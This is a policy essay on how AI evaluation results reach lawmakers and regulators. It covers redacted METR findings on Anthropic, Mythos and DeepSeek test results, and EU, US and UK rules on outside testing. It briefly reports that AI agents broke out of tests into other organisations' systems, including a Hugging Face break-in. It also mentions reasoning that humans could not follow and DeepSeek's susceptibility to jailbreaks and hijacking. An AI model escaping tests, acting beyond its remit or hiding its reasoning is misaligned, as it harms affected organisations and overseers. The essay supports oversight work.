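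OpenAI has reasonable grounds for some secrecy about unreleased models, since competitors would learn from the models' scores what it is about to launch. Delaying publication until release would solve this for most models, but not for one that OpenAI never releases and keeps using for its own research.

### The request from Parliament

On 27 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the complete METR report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

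On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White (2026) wrote in the company's reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it was withholding the redacted information because it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

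White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, considered them serious and thought the committee was right to examine them. The letter cites Dario Amodei's call in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and his more recent proposal for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

Byrne answered the same day with a narrower request. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), he accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but said this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

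Anthropic's first refusal is easier to defend than a second one would be. When White replied to the request for the full report, Byrne had not yet offered confidentiality, and the committee might have published it. Members of Parliament don't train frontier models, so a confidential copy could accelerate other developers only if it leaked. That risk is real, but to refuse again, Anthropic would have to argue that it outweighs the committee's need to see the evidence.

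The committee had asked about each redaction, but White gave one reason for all of them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a particular figure because a competitor could use it or because it was awkward. Explaining the redactions by category would have been a reasonable compromise, and METR's table provides a starting point.

Byrne's charge about competition is harder to assess, because two different motives would lead Anthropic to redact the same material. Anthropic gains commercially if its competitors can't copy its methods, and it could also sincerely believe that the world is safer if they advance more slowly. In Anthropic's favour, it let METR publish a conclusion that was unwelcome for a company calling for a slowdown, and reveal the private estimate from the August report.

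### Should the evidence be public?

In a September 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra argues for much more openness than METR's November report achieved. If evaluators published the evidence behind their conclusions, outsiders could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions, though they would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying.

Cotra thinks the industry will eventually need shared, enforced technical standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' safety claims are currently too vague to confirm or disprove, and nobody has enough concrete evidence to write good standards. In Cotra's view, the field most needs companies and outside investigators to produce and publish that evidence.

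Cotra expects publication to help developers learn about each other's safety work, which they mostly do through public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. It would let outside scientists join the discussion. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast. Publication would also make it easier to recognise a careless or overly friendly evaluator.

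Cotra accepts that complete openness isn't possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code. Even so, Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret the report's findings about as well as she can, which isn't true of the November report on Anthropic.

Developers have two main reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The risk of helping malicious actors is a very strong reason to withhold a test that shows how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and Cotra's argument doesn't require anyone to publish that. But this risk has little to do with the November redactions, which Anthropic justified by the danger of helping other developers.

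Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended those redactions on X. According to Brinsa, he conceded that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that publishing the details could hurt Anthropic commercially and help its competitors speed up. This is partly a safety argument, because if AI is already advancing too quickly, helping developers move faster would make the problem worse.

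Much of what Cotra wants companies to share doesn't raise this difficulty. If a competitor copied a better way of monitoring agents, everyone would probably be safer. But in a study of how fast AI research is going, some of the evidence about the danger is also evidence about how to make progress. An estimate of algorithmic progress can show the public that the risk is growing, but it can also show a competitor how much improvement is possible.

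It therefore seems sensible to require a much stronger reason for redacting evidence about safeguards than for redacting training methods. Even for training methods, a developer could often let the evaluator publish a range, or a growth rate without the technique. Outsiders can't judge whether this would have worked for the material Anthropic removed, but Anthropic did allow it for the benchmark scores, and the result was the most useful public evidence in the report.

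METR could have refused to publish under such heavy redactions. That would have protected the principle of open evidence, but the public would still have had only Anthropic's "not yet". Publishing was probably the better choice. Mowshowitz also wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. The danger is that other developers will treat redactions this heavy as a normal condition of publication.

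### Confidential readers

Byrne's proposal, that somebody else read the evidence in confidence, falls between full publication and trusting one evaluator. Mowshowitz suggests something similar for the United States. He thinks Congress should want to see the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the subject, and he endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

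A parliamentary committee answers to voters, unlike METR or Anthropic. If its members read the hidden evidence, they could say publicly, without revealing any secrets, whether they found METR's conclusion reasonable or too confident.

The members would need expert help, though, to interpret evidence that researchers at METR and Anthropic found ambiguous. UK AISI has the technical staff and is used to handling developers' secrets, but it relies on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, which might make it reluctant to contradict the company. If the evidence persuaded the committee that Britain needed a new law, the members would have to argue for it without being able to fully explain why.

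Board committees avoid the trade-secret problem almost entirely, since directors can already see the company's confidential information. They can also act on a warning, such as by delaying a release, so evaluators can usefully bring them complaints about access or ignored safety problems. They are much less useful for reassuring the public, because directors are responsible for the company's success and their approval would be one more private assurance.

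The most informative review of the November estimate might come from a second evaluator working under the same confidentiality terms but without seeing METR's conclusion first. The evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would help to know whether another team also arrived at around two. Anthropic would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets, which carries some risk, though less than publication.

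Showing the evidence only to these readers wouldn't provide most of the benefits Cotra hopes for, because other developers wouldn't learn from it and the wider scientific community couldn't test it. A time limit on redactions would help more. Training secrets tend to lose their value as competitors catch up or find better methods, so a contract could require the developer to release redacted material after, say, a year, or justify keeping it secret for longer. The AI Evaluator Forum already wants redactions to be temporary. In its letter to Parliament, Anthropic promises to keep assessing the trade-off but sets no date for releasing anything.

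## How do test results reach lawmakers and regulators?

Few lawmakers have the time or training to read an evaluator's full report, so somebody usually has to explain it to them. This job, policy translation, involves restating what a test result shows, how certain it is and which options it bears on, so that a legislator or regulator can act on it. Evaluators do some of this work, as do developers, ministers, journalists and policy bodies such as think tanks, research centres, parliamentary committees and units inside agencies. Any of them can drop a caveat or add a claim when restating a result.

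### Who does the explaining

Officials usually hear from the developer first, because it publishes the system card with the model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, points out that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card gives no count of the unknown software flaws the model had found. The figure of "thousands" came from Anthropic's launch posts, so officials who relied on those posts saw a larger claim with less evidence to check it against.

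Evaluators' own reports tend to keep the caveats, since the people who ran the tests know the tests' weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is also short enough for a busy official to read in full, and it ends with advice for organisations.

Private briefings are quicker and can cover secrets. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to warn them about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). In June, Andy Ogles, who chairs a House cybersecurity subcommittee, said the House Homeland Security Committee had held briefings with the leading AI laboratories. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with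 guests including Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Outsiders can't compare what officials heard at such meetings with what the tests found, or tell whether a developer giving a briefing left out bad results.

Some test results reach lawmakers and regulators through syntheses, which are reports that pool many results. One is the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepared with support from over 30 countries and international bodies. They concluded that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Another, UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, draws together the institute's own tests. A synthesis can give lawmakers an overview that no single test could, but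 it goes out of date quickly.

Think tanks propose policy options, usually based on evidence that others produced. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, urges policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, opens by stating as fact that Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic made that claim, but a reader could easily miss its source.

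Testimony lets lawmakers question evaluators directly. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents held on 30 September 2026. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that roughly 700 of them took part. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn how soon AI systems might communicate in ways that people can't follow. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", meaning that it had already happened. The evidence behind his answer was narrower. Researchers had found that one OpenAI model's reasoning was not entirely in English and not fully understandable.

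Witnesses also pass on other people's results. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's own estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. Chris Meserole, who runs the developers' Frontier Model Forum, testified at a House hearing in June (House Homeland Security Committee, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership*, 2026). His written testimony (Meserole, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Mythos and UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, so lawmakers received a government institute's findings from a representative of the industry it tests.

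### No successes in 50 runs

Suppose an evaluator has a model try to break into a simulated company network 50 times, and it fails every time. This doesn't prove that the model can't do it, though an official might read the result that way.

If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. That chance is 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 6%. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives about the same bound.) The test therefore can't rule out a success rate as high as about 600 in 10,000 similar uses, though the true rate could be zero. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a success.

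An attacker can also try more than once. At a success rate of 6%, ten independent attempts would give a 46% chance of at least one success.

A policy translator has to add several things before an official can use the result. The answers here are invented:

| What to add | What it might be in this case |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The public version with its safeguards on, against a network with no defenders |
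| Effort | Two engineers spent a week improving the prompts and tools |
| What people can do without the model | An expert needs 20 hours, and a novice with a search engine almost never succeeds |
| Threshold | The developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards above a 1% success rate |
| Options | Run more tests, add the safeguards now, release only to vetted users, or accept the uncertainty |

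With a threshold of 1%, the test is inconclusive, because the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. About 250 more runs without a success would bring the upper bound below 1%. Telling an official this is useful, because they might otherwise take "no successes" as permission to go ahead.

How often people succeed without the model matters just as much. If a model raised novices' success rate to 6%, that could be alarming if they never succeeded with a search engine, but it would change little if they already succeeded 5% of the time.

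The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the tests. The UK AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a model that fails in one area may still be useful in another. The model can also change. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an attack on industrial control systems. If it had ten attempts, as it did on the institute's other simulation, the upper bound on its success rate would have been about 26%. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint was still called Mythos Preview, so an official who remembered only the name would have had no reason to suspect that the earlier result was out of date.

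CAISI, the American institute, presents a zero success rate for attacks well in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST prints CAISI's overall judgement separately from the results. CAISI judges that GLM-5.2 is "probably" harder to hijack than other models with public weights, and reports that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. Readers can see both the hedge and the main reason for it, which is that somebody might write a new attack.

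### DeepSeek and "foreign AI"

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how far a political statement can go beyond the test results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model did better on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, that model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

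Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". He said DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

Lutnick added the word "foreign". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, DeepSeek, so its results are not evidence about French or Korean models. Lutnick also turned a security finding into a general warning against using the models. The hijacking results would have supported more specific advice, such as not letting a DeepSeek agent handle passwords.

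Some details also disappeared. i-HLS reported that American and Chinese models performed similarly on science and general knowledge. Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models rather than DeepSeek's own service, a difference that would matter to a company choosing between the two.

Even the size of the gap changed in the retelling. NIST's summary gives it as over 20%, and i-HLS gives it as up to 80%. Both figures could be right. For example, if one model solves 45 of 100 tasks and another solves 25, the gap is 20 percentage points, but the first model solves 80% more tasks than the second.

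CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

"Eight months behind" is a good translation of the test results because anyone can understand it, but it is an average, and the gap varies by subject. V4 scored 90% on one science benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but an estimated 32% on hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5.5's 71%.

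The finding on cost had also reversed. In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Anyone still quoting the 2025 evaluation would be wrong about price, though perhaps right about security, which the V4 evaluation doesn't cover.

### What doubles every four months?

METR's time horizon was likely to appeal to officials because it expresses AI progress in hours of human work. UK AISI uses the same type of measure for hacking, but requires a model to succeed 80% of the time rather than half. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

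In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. It also calculated from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks was doubling about every 4.2 months.

In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter sent to business leaders on 15 April, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) reported UK AISI's assessment that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every 8 months previously. IAPS then repeated this as the British government's assessment.

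The ministers left out the units. UK AISI had measured the length of certain hacking exercises, not capabilities in general, and a model that can do a 32-minute task instead of a 16-minute one isn't twice as capable in any obvious sense. The ministers could have written that the length of hacking exercise AI can reliably complete was doubling about every five months, which would have been nearly as short and much closer to the evidence.

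The difference between 4 and 4.7 months also matters, because doubling every 4 months means growth by a factor of 8 over a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means a factor of about 6. The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos, which did much better than the February trend predicted. But the AI Security Institute later wrote that it was unclear whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 were part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

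The letter left out reasons to think the results could understate or overstate what the models can do. UK AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and this limit understates their abilities. But the exercises cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the institute could tell that Mythos had exceeded what the exercises could measure, but not by how much.

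### Mythos Preview

When Bessent and Powell met with bank CEOs to warn them about Mythos, UK AISI had not yet published its test results. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, confirmed the meeting in a television interview. Officials may have had private evidence, but the public had little besides Anthropic's account.

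UK AISI published its results the following week. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step simulated attack that the institute later gave to Sol. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

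The AI Security Institute judged that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

Journalists interpreted this test differently. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, presents it as a warning. Quinn, writing about the same test for DIGIT, concluded that the question was still undecided.

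British officials disagreed about the size of the change too. Kendall and Jarvis described Mythos as "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model UK AISI had previously assessed. Six days later, the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. In that letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) called Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, but also "a clear escalation in capability". UK AISI had reported continued improvement on the separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on the multi-step attacks, so each description fits part of the evidence.

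Neither letter mentioned the missing defenders. The omission probably did little harm, because the advice was sensible either way. The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and follow guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's advisory body. Black told operators to assess the risk under their existing security duties. The omission would have mattered much more if the government had been deciding whether to ban the model.

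In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) re-examined the public evidence. Anthropic had announced a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and Epoch examined the two skills separately. It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of those benchmarks were UK AISI's own tests, so this isn't wholly independent confirmation. It still suggests that "incrementally" understates the improvement in exploitation.

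The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

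Epoch AI also found that some of the public argument arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. People who thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 had sometimes been looking at results for the earlier, weaker version.

Podcast host Rob Wiblin was undecided about whether people had overstated Mythos, but he argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the right response depends on what the model can do and where the trend is heading, rather than on how far it is ahead of other models. That seems right for the advice in the British letters, since a company with weak passwords should fix them whether Mythos was seven months early or on time.

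### Leicht's three problems

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht predicted several of these difficulties before the DeepSeek and Mythos evaluations. Besides shared donors, he describes three problems with how evaluators' results enter politics.

Leicht calls one problem the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. Most results have the form "the model does x under conditions y". People who already worry about x see confirmation that the model can do it, while sceptics point to y and reply that the model misbehaved because somebody told it to. Leicht thinks this makes it hard to agree on a threshold. He proposes testing more of what models do unprompted and explaining how much harm would follow from a misuse result.

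Some of these disagreements may be easier to fix than Leicht feared. In the Mythos argument, people were comparing different checkpoints, and better labels would have helped. The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to dismiss in the usual way, since nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. But even if lawmakers agreed on the facts, they would still face policy questions that tests of American models can't answer. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that China wouldn't pause if America did, and Gallego doubted that such a controlled society would let rogue agents loose.

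Another problem is that dramatic findings attract more attention. A frightening headline works almost as well if the model misbehaved in 1% of runs as in 50%, so the number that matters most to a regulator is the first detail that gets left out. Evaluators do publish dull and mixed findings, as Epoch AI did about Mythos, but its review came out about two months after the ministers' letter. In the DeepSeek case, most of the drama came from a politician, and evaluators can't prevent that by writing more carefully.

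Leicht also worries that officials will get used to results that change nothing. If a test shows a serious danger, he argues, releasing the model anyway is a scandal, and evaluators should say so loudly. If a test only shows where the technology is heading, dramatic coverage uses up credibility that evaluators will need later, because opponents of regulation can point to each alarming model that caused no disaster. He wants every evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and to state whether the result concerns this model or future ones.

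There is evidence for this worry. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the Senate was in recess during a week of alarming news about OpenAI's models in September 2026. But a recess is weak evidence of indifference, and the Senate held its hearing before the end of the month. The tests of Mythos led two ministers and a regulator to write to companies within about two weeks of the announcement. So officials do react to results, though in this case they told potential victims to protect themselves and placed no limits on the developer. A critic could reasonably call that a milder form of the same problem.

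### Should evaluators recommend action?

Leicht suggests that a neutral body could combine the evaluators' results and make recommendations in their place. The case for leaving recommendations to the evaluators is that they understand the evidence best, and that if they say nothing, somebody who understands it less well will make recommendations instead. Evaluators also want their work to matter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

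At the Senate hearing, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning open to human inspection. The day before, Apollo had published an essay arguing that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. All of this may be good advice, but senators should know that Apollo sells evaluations and a monitoring product and would benefit if they followed it.

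Evaluators also know little about much of what a policy has to take into account. At the same hearing, a law professor, Paul Ohm, explained how liability law might apply to AI agents, and an industrial security executive, Kurt Gaudette, pointed out that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. Someone who only tests models could easily recommend a defence that those utilities can't afford.

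The British arrangement is a reasonable compromise. UK AISI tracks how fast models' hacking ability is growing, the National Cyber Security Centre turns this into advice for businesses, and ministers decide what to ask of companies. This is close to the old distinction between assessing a risk and managing it. Evaluators can still recommend action. They are well placed to suggest a further test or a fix for a flaw they found, and to say whether a result crosses a threshold set by somebody else. They can also make conditional recommendations that leave the acceptable level of risk to people who answer to the public, such as "if you won't accept a success rate above 1%, don't release this model until someone has run 250 more tests".

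In return, policy bodies should let the evaluator check how they describe its results before publishing the description. A short check would probably have caught "capabilities are doubling". If a minister ignores the correction, an independent evaluator can publish it. UK AISI is in a harder position because it belongs to the department that Kendall runs. AISI's later post on hacking ability gave the 4.7-month estimate and the missing caveats, but didn't mention the letter.

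## What does the law require?

In 2026, METR, Apollo and UK AISI tested frontier models mainly because developers agreed to let them. Of the rules adopted by the EU, the United States and Britain by December 2026, only the EU's Code of Practice calls for outsiders to test a model before release, and signing it is voluntary. Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the company follows the law and its own safety framework, and won't have to test a model.

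| Rule | Who must commission the work | Who does it | Who receives the result | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A developer that has signed | Qualified outsiders whom the developer chooses | The developer and the EU AI Office | The developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Nobody, but the EU may start an evaluation | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | The Commission | New safeguards, restrictions or a recall |
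| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer, every year from 2028 | An auditor whom the developer chooses | The developer, with redacted copies for the state and the public | Fines, if the audit reveals a violation |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Anyone the developer chooses to invite | The public, through the developer's own account | Nothing automatic |
| US federal framework | Nobody | CAISI, by agreement | Federal agencies and the developer | No published rule |
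| United Kingdom | Nobody | UK AISI, by agreement | The government and the developer | The developer decides |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models make possible. The Code sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This reduces the company's paperwork and legal uncertainty.

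A developer that has signed the Code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model, in addition to running its own tests. This requirement is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they see. The AI Office has held a workshop on what should count as qualified and independent, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

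Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, so a new flagship model shouldn't normally qualify.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable given how few evaluators there are, but a developer could make its search fail by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse. The AI Office would have to judge from the developer's written justification whether the search was genuine.

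The results reach the AI Office in a Model Report, which the developer normally submits by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can submit it up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The developer can't redact the Model Report unless national security law requires it. The report must include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It includes the outside evaluators' own reports only as far as their confidentiality agreements allow, so the AI Office could receive the scores without the evaluators' full interpretation of them.

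Even if the results are bad, the developer decides whether to proceed. It compares the risk with criteria it wrote itself, adding a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and withhold or withdraw the model where necessary. It must also tell the AI Office whether and how the outside evaluators influenced its decision.

The Code gives evaluators more freedom once a model is on the market. The developer must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable public version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can't normally delay or block publication for more than 30 business days. METR accepted much worse terms for several of its reports in 2026. But this part of the Code covers only models on the market, so it wouldn't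 have helped METR publish what it learned about the pace of research inside Anthropic.

### When the Commission does the testing

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, so the EU doesn't have to rely on evaluators the developer picked. The AI Office can do this to check whether the developer is complying, if the documents the developer has provided don't settle the question. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The European Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

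The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, including to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. Apollo and Transluce had to negotiate for far less access at OpenAI. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers do.

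Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and what contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI in November 2026, so a strict approach would rule out some of the most experienced teams for a year or more. The regulation only requires the Commission to take such ties into account, which leaves it some discretion. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission. They may have fewer such ties but less experience testing frontier models.

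The Commission chooses the expert, though the developer can object. This is close to the publicly appointed auditor that Stein and colleagues described.

Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission can request new safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's global annual turnover. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and a worrying test score alone wouldn't be enough.

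The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers often. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They praised the existing staff but wrote that constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments in frontier AI.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests went to providers of the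 most advanced models around the world.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

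The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so the Act may not apply to them. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures.

Developers that signed the Code agreed that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. That supports the Commission's side, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers would apply only after some of the most dangerous moments had passed. AI agents used inside a company can do damage months before the company releases the model they run on, even if it never releases that model.

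The European Commission is at least interested in how companies use their models internally. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's *Call for participants* also invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

### American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law closely follows the other two in its definitions, thresholds and structure (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

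The audit requirement sets Illinois apart. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no evaluators could comply by saying so. Existing frameworks already allow for this. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise of evaluations by outsiders "as appropriate" and OpenAI's promise to use them "when available and feasible".

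New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped from the law after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent to the Illinois audit.

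The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to describe their outside testing, as California does. From 1 January 2028, a company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains frontier models must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor has to establish whether the company did what its framework promised, but a company could faithfully carry out a weak framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work.

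The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts, so a large accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic therefore couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor while it owns part of Goodfire. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so lawyers could argue about whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic counts. The auditor may charge a fee if it doesn't depend on the findings.

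These rules wouldn't have solved the problem in Gujarat. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories did, and the Act doesn't provide for random assignment, a central fund or back-checks.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, along with any other material it reasonably needs. But the developer can require the auditor to read this material on the premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The final report must explain the methods, assess the developer's internal controls, and list any material violations and conflicts of interest.

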